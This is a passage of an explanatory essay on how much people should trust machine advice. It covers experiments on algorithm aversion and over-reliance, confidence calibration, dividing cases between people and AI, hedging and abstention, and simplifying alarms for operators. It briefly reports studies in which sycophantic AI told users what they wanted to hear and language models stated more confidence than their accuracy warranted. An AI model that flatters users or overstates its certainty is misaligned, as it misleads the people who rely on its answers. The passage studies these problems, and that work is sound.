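If nearly all drug alerts are irrelevant, hospital staff who override 98% of them may be doubting them about as much as they should. To show that people doubt a machine too much, a researcher has to know how well the machine performs and how well people would do without it. Some experiments measure both, and in several of them most people turned down a machine that was clearly better than they were. In other experiments, people followed bad advice more readily because it came from a machine.

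### Turning down a better forecaster

The best-known evidence of excessive doubt comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied how people choose between a human forecaster and a more accurate statistical model. Choosing the human can lead to worse decisions, because algorithms usually forecast better. The paper cites a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average.

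In the first study, 361 people read the application details of past business students and forecast how each student had ranked in the class. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results beside their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. Other groups saw only the model's results, only their own, or nothing. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay, and made ten forecasts. Later studies repeated this with other payment rules and with a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers.

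People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not. Even those who had seen it outperform them were less likely to bet on it, although the difference was not statistically clear in one of the four studies that made this comparison.

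Confidence ratings from the first study suggest why. People who had seen neither the model's forecasting performance nor their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among people who had seen both, the ratings were 2.63 and 2.66. Seeing the mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model but hardly changed their confidence in themselves, although their own mistakes were larger.

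Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. It came within five percentiles of a student's true rank less than one time in five, and people may have expected better. The practice forecasts were also noisy. Of the 90 people in the first study who saw both sets of results, only 61 saw the model do better. On the airline task, though, 91% saw the model do better, and seeing its forecasts still made people less willing to use it, which is hard to explain as a sensible reading of the evidence.

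In another study, people chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or a stranger's. Those who had seen the model err were still less willing to bet on it, so pride in their own work was not the only reason people avoided it. But people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than others had when the alternative was their own.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a similar result. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second, and a computer aid gave its answer after they had given theirs. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten random photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of those who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

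### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a mistake they would forgive in a colleague makes a machine look broken. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues developed this idea for automated aids, and Dietvorst and colleagues list the desire for perfect forecasts among the causes earlier writers proposed.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two forecasting experiments in which people turned against an AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human forecaster, not when it did worse than they had expected of the AI. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger.

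In Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task, people remained averse to the model even though its errors were only about half as large as theirs. This counts against the idea that people hold machines to the standard of a competent person, because aversion should then fade as machines improve. Perhaps the participants overestimated human forecasters, since seeing their own errors did not lower their confidence in themselves. In that case, telling people that machines make mistakes would help less than showing people how often they make mistakes themselves.

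### Doubting people who use AI

Managers may also doubt work because a machine helped produce it. Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues asked supervisors whether they trusted an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not judge the quality of the work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the supervisors trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had.

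These figures come from one of six experiments, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) in the Israeli science magazine Hayadan. Five were games in which participants' earnings were affected by whether they trusted someone, and the other asked academic supervisors about real work by graduate students. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even when their employer encourages AI, while Blizovsky writes that the loss is then no longer statistically significant. Both could be right if a small loss remains.

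It seems well established that people are trusted less when they disclose that they used AI. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. All 13 found this effect, for example when people disclosed using AI to grade students or write a cover letter.

These experiments do not establish that the penalty is too large. A supervisor who has not assessed a report has to guess how good it is, and Lockey and Gillespie's survey suggests that many employees do pass on AI output without evaluating it. A cleaner test holds the work constant. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes one in which listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human-made music until they learned that AI had made it, after which they would pay much less for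 it. Listeners may reasonably care who made a song, though, and a manager who wants a correct sales figure has less reason to care who calculated it.

### A quiz that measured both errors

Few studies measure both too much and too little trust in the same people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did so in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On the bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers and then gave a final answer. When the team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team stuck with its own answer 3.9% of the time. When the team was right and at least one AI was wrong, the team gave up its right answer 1.7% of the time.

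Teams began with the right answer to 42.8% of the questions, and an AI had the right answer to another 38.4%. The teams therefore lost about 1.5 right answers per 100 questions by doubting the AI when it was right, and at most 0.7 by trusting it when it was wrong. Each answer was worth ten points, so they lost about twice as many points through doubt as through misplaced trust. Both losses were small compared with the gain from using the AI, since the teams finished with 81.7% of their answers right.

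The figure for doubt is low partly because, in about half of all cases, teams had no answer or were not confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. They were much more likely to reject an AI's right answer when the other AI agreed with their own wrong one, doing so 64.5% of the time. Not all of these were errors of judgement, since siding with two votes against one is often sensible. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time.

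In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer by itself unless the team muted it, and wrong answers lost points. Teams more often trusted the AI too much than too little, muting it later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and earlier in 18%. The early mutes, though, came nearly ten questions too soon in a game of twenty. Gor and colleagues worked out the ideal moment in hindsight, so teams could not have avoided some of these mistakes.

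The agents in these tournaments used models such as GPT-4.1, which are now well out of date, and the questions were deliberately hard for AI. So the results are better evidence about how people decide than about how much they should trust a current model.

### Evidence that people trust machines too much

People can use a machine's advice differently when they see it before making their own judgment. In another version of the soldier task, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the aid's verdict before they answered. The students erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The researchers concluded that people were more likely to rely on the aid too much than too little.

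With a reliable aid, however, under-reliance could cause more mistakes in total than over-reliance. If the aid is right about 90 photographs in 100, a 13% error rate on those 90 produces about 12 mistakes, and a 27% error rate on the other ten produces about three. This calculation treats the rates as simple counts, although the researchers derived them from a signal detection measure. Students would also have made some of these mistakes without any aid.

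Students also faced a different decision in each version. In one, they took advice on each photograph, and in the other they decided whether to hand over all ten at once. A person may accept a lot of advice from a machine and still refuse to let it take over the job.

Some people prefer a machine's advice from the start. Irlenbusch cites a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues that documented this tendency, called algorithm appreciation. Dietvorst and colleagues' own data also show signs of it. In all four studies that included a group with no experience of either forecaster, that group was more confident in the model than in the human. People became averse to the model only after they had seen it make mistakes.

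Appreciation of algorithms can turn into what one group of economists calls algorithm credulity. In their prediction experiments, people were more likely to follow poor advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. Irlenbusch also describes experiments in which people followed AI advice that contradicted other information they had. In a study of delegated investing, people showed no general aversion to algorithms. They cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm produced them, but had trouble telling skill from luck.

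Survey results are mixed. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that, among 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes the same twofold gap, probably from the same survey. In a Quinnipiac University poll covered by HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust*, fewer than a quarter of Americans trusted AI output most or almost all of the time, although 51% had used AI to research a topic.

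None of these surveys can show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because they did not measure how good the AI was at each person's work. An executive may be right to defer to AI on an unfamiliar tax question, and someone whose questions AI gets right only half the time is right not to trust it most of the time.

### What pushes people each way

Irlenbusch concludes that people have no general tendency to reject algorithms or defer to them, and that their reliance depends on the circumstances. Confidence in their own ability matters a lot. In one experiment, managers overestimated their own skill and so made hiring decisions themselves that they could have delegated to a better algorithm. Feedback on their own errors made them delegate more, but an explanation of how the algorithm weighed applicants did not. Time pressure also made people more willing to use an algorithm, because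 they became less sure of their own forecasts. The algorithm itself had not improved, so time pressure could presumably lead people to accept a bad one too.

Some people want to keep control whether a human or a machine would take over. Irlenbusch describes participants who underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. Evidence of an AI's performance made people use it more but rarely removed their wish to decide for themselves. In an experiment where people can choose only between themselves and a machine, this wish will look like distrust of machines.

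Concern about blame can make people less or more willing to use a machine. In one study, experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the harm that wrong advice could do. Workers have good reason to be cautious if their employer holds them responsible for a system they do not control. But people may also use a machine to shift blame away from themselves. In two experiments with real donations at stake, participants delegated moral choices to AI more often than to another person. In another experiment, people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed than if a person had.

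Workers also relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their results, or on beating others, than when it was fixed.

Whether operators should rely more on a machine depends on what they know. In a test of ways to screen teachers in Ghana, full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own grading habits. In a study of loan applications, however, people improved on the algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to check them against.

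### How much doubt does AI earn?

No single level of trust in "AI" can be right, because systems differ too much. The 16 agents that Gor and colleagues tested answered between 30% and 80% of the quiz questions correctly. An operator who expected any AI to be right 55% of the time would overestimate the worst agent and underestimate the best, each by 25 percentage points. Newer agents' performance also varies by task. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents that usually passed a strict test on one kind of audit workpaper nearly always failed it on another, so an operator may need to judge each system separately on each task.

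The quiz players partly managed to form such opinions. They knew the agents only by nicknames and began with no record of their performance, yet they tended to pick the better ones first. They muted AI teammates up to 30% more on topics that were hard for AI, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. Teams also got better at picking the right answer when the two AIs disagreed, improving from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%. But an operator who has learned how far to trust one version of a model has to check that opinion when the next version replaces it.

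Some uses of AI call for extra doubt. Irlenbusch cites a 2026 study in which sycophantic AI, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Another study found that language models may favour CVs written in a style like their own. An AI's agreement can therefore be weak evidence that the operator is right, and an AI may be a poor judge of AI-written work.

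The right amount of doubt also depends on the operator, because an expert may be right to reject advice that a beginner should take. In another study that Irlenbusch cites, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15%, and most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers.

### A test for excessive doubt

An operator doubts a machine too much if accepting more of its answers would reduce the total harm from errors, counting the time spent on checking as part of that harm. To find out, someone has to compare the machine and the operator on the same cases and weight each kind of error by how serious it is.

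Suppose a factory inspects 1,000 welds, of which 50 have cracks. The operator alone misses 5 cracks and rejects 60 sound welds. A machine misses 10 cracks and rejects 20 sound welds. Their errors overlap on 2 missed cracks and 10 rejected sound welds. Each needless rejection wastes an hour, and the table shows the total hours lost under two assumptions about how many hours a missed crack wastes.

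| Who decides | Cracks missed | Sound welds rejected | Cost if a missed crack costs 4 hours | Cost if a missed crack costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 5 | 60 | 80 | 560 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 20 | 60 | 1,020 |
| Reject if either finds a crack | 2 | 70 | 78 | 270 |

The machine makes 30 errors and the operator makes 65. If a missed crack means 4 hours lost, the operator should defer to the machine, as a simple error count suggests. If it means more than 8 hours lost, the operator working alone does better than the machine working alone and is justified in refusing to hand over the job.

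When a missed crack wastes 100 hours, the policy that loses the least time of these is to reject a weld if either the operator or the machine finds a crack. The operator should then accept every crack the machine reports but keep checking the welds it passes. Operators would trust the machine too little if they dismissed its crack reports, and too much if they stopped checking the welds it passes. If inspecting a weld takes the operator three minutes, inspecting all 1,000 adds 50 hours. That is well worth it when a missed crack wastes 100 hours, but when one wastes only 4, the added time makes the case for using the machine alone much stronger.

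To choose between the operator and the machine, the factory needs to test only the 71 welds on which they disagree, because both would treat the others the same way. It must test all 71, whatever the operator decided. If it tested only the welds the operator rejected, it would have the same problem as de Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor, who saw results only for the patients she chose to act on.

The answer may still be uncertain when serious errors are rare. Only 11 of the 71 welds have cracks. The operator found 8 and the machine found 3. If the two were equally good at finding cracks, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The factory would need several thousand more welds to be confident that the operator's doubt was saving it money.

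## How should a machine say how sure it is?

Few operators can test thousands of welds before deciding how far to trust a machine. Many machines provide a shortcut by attaching a confidence score to each output. If the scores are reliable, the operator can accept the outputs that are probably right and spend time on the rest.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a machine and an operator work on the same 100 cases. The machine is right 98% of the time on 80 of them and 58% of the time on the other 20. The operator alone is right 75% of the time on both groups. An operator who accepts every output gets 78.4 + 11.6 = 90 cases right. An operator who accepts the machine's output on the 80 cases where it is more accurate, and works out the other 20 alone, gets 78.4 + 15 = 93.4 right.

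The operator also needs to know which outputs to check, and calibrated confidence does not guarantee that. If 90 in 100 outputs are right, a machine that marks every output 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to check one output before another. The scores must also discriminate, which means that right outputs tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Scores can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated.

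The table compares four ways the same machine could score its outputs, assuming the operator accepts an output that seems more than 75% likely to be right.

| Score on the 80 easier cases | Score on the 20 harder cases | Cases right if the operator takes scores at face value | Cases right once the operator has learned what the scores mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 98% | 58% | 93.4 | 93.4 |
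| 99% | 85% | 90 | 93.4 |
| 70% | 55% | 75 | 93.4 |

A trusting operator accepts everything from the overconfident machine in the third row and rejects everything from the underconfident one in the last row. Rejecting everything gives the worst result in the table, even though the underconfident machine is just as good.

Anyone with a record of past scores and results can fix the last two machines by replacing each score with the share of outputs that were right at that score. This doesn't help the machine in the first row, because all its outputs have the same score. Poor discrimination is therefore harder to fix than poor calibration.

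The gain from 90 to 93.4 also depends on the operator being better than the machine at the 20 harder cases. An operator who got only half of them right would finish with 88.4 and would do better to accept all of the machine's answers.

### When the score points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm a bad confidence score does in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, then gave a final answer. The advice was right on 10 of the puzzles.

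On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, with right advice labelled high and wrong advice labelled low. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the remaining five, the label was medium. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by 2 points when they did not.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but the experiment mostly tested discrimination. Answers with a calibrated score of 90% are wrong one time in ten, whereas these labels were either always helpful or always misleading. Real scores probably fall between those extremes. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

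The labels misled people both when the advice was wrong and when it was right. People who started with the right answer gave it up more often when wrong advice was labelled high confidence. People who started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when right advice was labelled low confidence, though most switched when it was labelled high confidence.

Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was, from 1 to 4. Advice with matching labels scored 2.21 and advice with misleading labels 2.09, a small difference that suggests people had some sense of which labels to believe. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a difference about five times as large. A developer who judged a system by its users' ratings would therefore have a reason to make it sound surer than it should.

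### Can people learn to correct a score?

An operator who works with the same machine for long enough might learn to read a misleading confidence score correctly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as having more dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the score meant.

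The AI was right half the time, and someone who used its confidence scores perfectly could have told whether it was right in 97% of trials. For one group, the dividing line between right and wrong answers was a score of 50%. A second group had an overconfident AI, with the line at about 75%, and a third had an underconfident AI, with the line at about 25%. The fourth group's AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

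| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident and underconfident AIs did as well as the standard group. The reversed score was much harder to use, and 44% of the people who had it never got far above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

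Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy a person expects from it, v:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its score. After each trial, both values move in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. People in the overconfident group learned to trust the AI less overall but to pay more attention to its score. On average, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. With these values, a person would at first have taken a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right, and by the end only about 13%. Their reading of a stated 90% would have risen from about 86% to 99%.

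These participants learned much more than Holland and Neyedli's, whose trust did not follow an aid's changing reliability even with feedback. This task made learning easier because participants had no real opinion of their own to defend, the score was extremely informative, and the rule never changed. Li and Steyvers note that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model would have this difficulty, since she sees results for only some of her patients.

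Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, presumably because it offset their reluctance to take advice. But if people can learn to discount an overconfident score within 50 trials, the benefit may not last, and they may discount the next machine's scores too.

### Which cases should people decide?

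A system can show a good confidence score to the person making the decision, or use the score to select which cases a person sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to choose between these two uses for yes-or-no decisions and tests the answer on fact-checking.

Their method rests on one function, V(x). Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x, and can also look for evidence, classifies the statement correctly. The AI alone would call the statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best a designer can do for that statement is

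W(x) = the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x

A person should decide if V(x) is the largest, and the AI should decide otherwise. A person who weighed all the evidence properly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Letting the AI decide alone therefore helps only if people give its information too little weight or otherwise misuse it.

The shape of V also determines how much to tell people. If the curve bends upward like a bowl, people do better with exact figures than with averages. In the experiment, participants were right about 73% of the time when the AI's figure was 24% and about 79% of the time when it was 81%, an average of 76%. If they had seen only the midpoint of those two figures, about 53%, they would have been right about 63% of the time.

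This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the designer handles other cases. If so, a researcher can measure V once and predict the results of many designs without testing each one.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance of a larger prize. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without web access. The researchers took the probability it gave to the word "true" rather than "false", and recalibrated it using the share of statements at each score that were true. They told participants that the figures were calibrated and checked that the participants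 understood this.

Overall, participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%, but the differences were large at some values of the AI's figure. When the figure was 50%, the AI could do no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI.

The best design therefore let the AI decide cases outside that range and showed people its figure for cases inside it. In September 2024, the researchers tested this design and four others on new participants.

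| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| People, with the AI's figure reduced to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its exact figure | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% |

The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of every result. The largest error was for people without the AI's figure, who did slightly better than predicted. This is probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also a little easier for people, so people and machines tend to struggle with the same cases.

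People who had to make every decision clearly benefited from seeing the AI's confidence, and three levels worked as well as an exact percentage. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing its confidence on the remaining cases made almost no difference, because low confidence gave people little information. The gain then came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

Dividing up the work also saved time. Participants spent about 45 seconds on each statement when they saw the AI's figure and decided every case themselves. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, the average fell by about 25 seconds, which is more than half, and accuracy rose.

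The experiment could not reveal one weakness of this design, because the researchers already knew which statements were true. In ordinary use, nobody looks at the automated cases, so no operator would notice if the AI became less accurate on them and its calibration drifted. Someone would have to check a random sample of these cases from time to time. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues show that a designer can use a different measure of success. If some errors mattered more than others, the range of cases sent to people would change.

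### Why people gave the AI too little weight

People may under-respond to an AI because they undervalue its output or overvalue their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate these causes by estimating how participants combined the AI's figure with their own evidence. A simple version of their model expresses each source's evidence in log-odds, and the correct weight on each is 1 if the two sources are independent. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

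Suppose true and false statements are equally common. The AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a participant's own search, properly weighed, suggests 30%. Combining the two correctly gives 63%, so the participant should call it true. A participant who instead weights the AI's evidence by 0.8 and their own by 1.6 gets 44% and calls it false.

Overconfidence was a far larger problem than doubt about the AI. Removing overconfidence from the model raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while removing the doubt raised it by only 0.1. The participants' own ratings also showed overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

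Professionals may be different. An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the doctor's own reading. In the same example, a radiologist would arrive at 41% and also reject the AI's answer, but mainly because they doubt the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two studies of very different tasks. If it is right, a better confidence score might help the radiologists, but the fact-checkers would gain more from seeing their own error rates.

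Participants also worked less when the AI's confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%. Averaged over all statements, showing the figure reduced web searching and other measures of effort by about a tenth. The quality of people's own evidence hardly suffered, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Some of this reduction is sensible, since checking helps least where the machine is most likely to be right. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and led to worse decisions than a less precise one.

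### Does a better AI change the answer?

An August 2026 revision of the study repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best design would leave 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. If people saw the AI's figure and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

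These results assume that people would respond to a figure from the new model as they did to the same figure from the old one. They might well give more weight to a model with a better reputation. The database also contains errors. When the researchers examined 20 of the new model's supposed mistakes, 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous label, so the model was probably more accurate than reported.

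The comparison suggests that under-response matters more as machines improve. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's figure did about as well as the AI. On these estimates, a person who makes the final decision in every case with the newer model would add more errors than they remove.

### Confidence in words

Language models can state a probability when asked, but the answer may be a poor guide. In the same study, GPT-4o's stated probabilities classified only 67.5% of statements correctly, even after recalibration. Calling every statement true would have scored about 66%, so the stated figures were nearly useless. Agarwal and colleagues point out that stated figures often seem to be rounded, which loses information. The probabilities the model assigned to the words "true" and "false" did better, at 73.3%. However, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that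 commercial services typically do not give users access to a model's internal probabilities, so this method is often unavailable.

Most users never ask for a confidence figure and have to judge how sure a machine is from its wording. Hedges such as "probably" and "I think" show that a speaker is not fully committed to a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably track their internal confidence. It also warns that wrong information in fluent, persuasive prose increases the risk of over-reliance. The main finding of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is that people rely too much on overconfident language models.

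Models may also hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favoured being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. In work from 2023, models that explained their reasoning reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good the explanation was. Another study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may need the explanation most.

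Even an honest hedge can mislead if the reader interprets it differently. For example, a model may use "likely" for anything above 55%, while an operator takes it to mean 80%. *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* (2026) examines how models and people differ in how they read such phrases. Adding a calibrated number to the phrase would reduce this problem.

A model can be justifiably confident in each claim of a long answer even when the whole answer has a substantial chance of containing a mistake. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is only a 67% chance that all 20 are right. A single warning at the top would not help the reader find a mistake. *U-Lens* (2026) treats dealing with uncertainty as a continuing task for the reader, who has to locate the doubtful parts, judge them and decide what to do about them.

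### When should a machine decline to answer?

A machine can also abstain, or give no answer, when it is too unsure. Whether a model learns to do this depends partly on how its developers score it. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. The machine in the first example would gain 11.6 points by guessing on its 20 harder cases and none by abstaining, so a developer who trained or selected models by this score would favour guessing.

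A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability q of being right is worth

q − (1 − q) × k

This is positive only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%, the operator's own accuracy. A guess on one of the harder cases would then be worth 0.58 − 0.42 × 3 = −0.68 points, so the machine should leave the case to the operator. If the operator is a beginner who is right only half the time, the penalty should be one point, and the machine should answer.

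Scoring rules that reward guessing may plausibly explain why models hedge so little, but Ulmer and colleagues' findings do not isolate the cause. People may prefer confident answers, as Fregosi and colleagues' usefulness ratings suggest, and developers who train models on those preferences would then teach them to sound sure.

An operator may lose very little when a machine abstains. In the fact-checking experiment, people who handled the AI's uncertain cases without seeing its exact figure did almost as well as those who saw it. An operator could lose more when a drafting tool abstains, because even a doubtful draft may contain useful material.

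### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models, in published documents on model behavior, to be honest about uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude, the company's model, should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The document's standards for professional work include knowing the limits of one's expertise and being honest about mistakes. One reason it gives for honesty, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AI tells them as it becomes more capable and influential.

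OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also suggested that a model should express uncertainty when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. Unlike the test scores that reward guessing, the ranking places abstaining above being wrong, and it counts unnecessary hedging as a fault.

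OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The document now defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under a new section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model should flag evidence that it is misaligned or that oversight has been compromised. He describes OpenAI's document as mainly rules of action and Anthropic's as mainly an account of good character.

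This difference is of little use to an operator deciding whether to accept an answer, because both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An operator could check whether a model's confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy on a particular job by tallying how often its confident answers are right and how often its hedged answers are.

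### Does hedging breed distrust?

A machine that constantly expresses doubt may lose its operators' trust even if it performs well. In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, participants often rejected correct advice when its confidence was low, and they found low-confidence advice less useful in general. Attaching a warning to every answer also doesn't help operators decide which answers to check.

A machine that hedges too often can leave the operator with fewer right answers than one that never hedges. In the opening example, the operator gets 90 cases right by accepting every answer, and 93.4 if the machine hedges on only the 20 harder cases. Each easier case it also hedges on lowers the expected total by 0.23, because the operator is right 75% of the time on those cases and the machine 98%. Hedging on 15 of the 80 easier cases therefore removes the gain, and hedging on 30 reduces the total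 to 86.5. If constant hedging led the operator to reject every answer, the total would be only 75.

People can adjust to a machine that only understates its confidence, as the group given an underconfident AI did in Li and Steyvers' study. But that group got immediate feedback, and the AI's confidence scores were still higher when it was right. If every answer had the same hedge, experience would not help people use the hedge to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

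Selective hedging may even increase trust. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. A hedge helps only if the machine is wrong more often when it hedges. A useful hedge also identifies what the operator should check. An operator can check "The 2023 sales figure may be out of date" in a minute, but "this report may contain errors" could lead a worried operator to recheck every page.

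## How can information be simplified for an operator without losing what matters?

A good simplification saves the operator work but keeps the facts, the limits within which they hold, their uncertainty and anything else that would change the decision. A warning that a report may contain errors is quick to read, but it does not help the operator find them. A designer can test a simplification by giving some operators the short version and others the full one, then comparing their decisions.

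Information can be simplified by making it easier to use or by leaving some of it out. Defining a term, putting the urgent item first, doing a sum for the operator and plotting a column of figures all reduce effort without removing information. Leaving something out is harmless only if no decision depends on it. A driver can do without the engine's exact temperature but needs to know when the engine is about to overheat.

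*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, by Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025), sorts simplification errors into loss, gain and distortion. Its scoring system breaks the original text into single claims and checks for each one in the new version. It gives four penalty points for a false addition and two for a missing claim, weights the researchers chose by their own judgement. For an operator, a missing claim can be worse than a false one, because a false claim may at least look suspicious.

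### One alarm, five displays

Suppose hospital software raises an alarm when a patient's readings suggest a serious infection. Of the last 1,000 patients, 20 had an infection. The alarm sounded for 16 of those 20 and for 49 of the other 980. Of the 65 alarms, 30 were for patients recovering from surgery. Only 3 of those 30 had an infection, because many patients have a fast pulse and a raised temperature after an operation. The ward gives antibiotics at once if the chance of infection is at least 20%, and otherwise does a blood test first.

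The alarm now sounds for a patient who had surgery yesterday. The table shows five ways to display it.

| Display | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Infection score: 87" | How this patient ranks against others | What 87 means and why the score is high |
| "High risk of infection" | The need to do something | How likely an infection is, and that most alarms are false |
| "This alarm detects 80% of infections and sounds for 5% of patients without one" | The alarm's accuracy | The chance that this patient has an infection |
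| "Of 65 patients with this alarm, 16 had an infection" | The average chance, about 25% | The difference that surgery makes |
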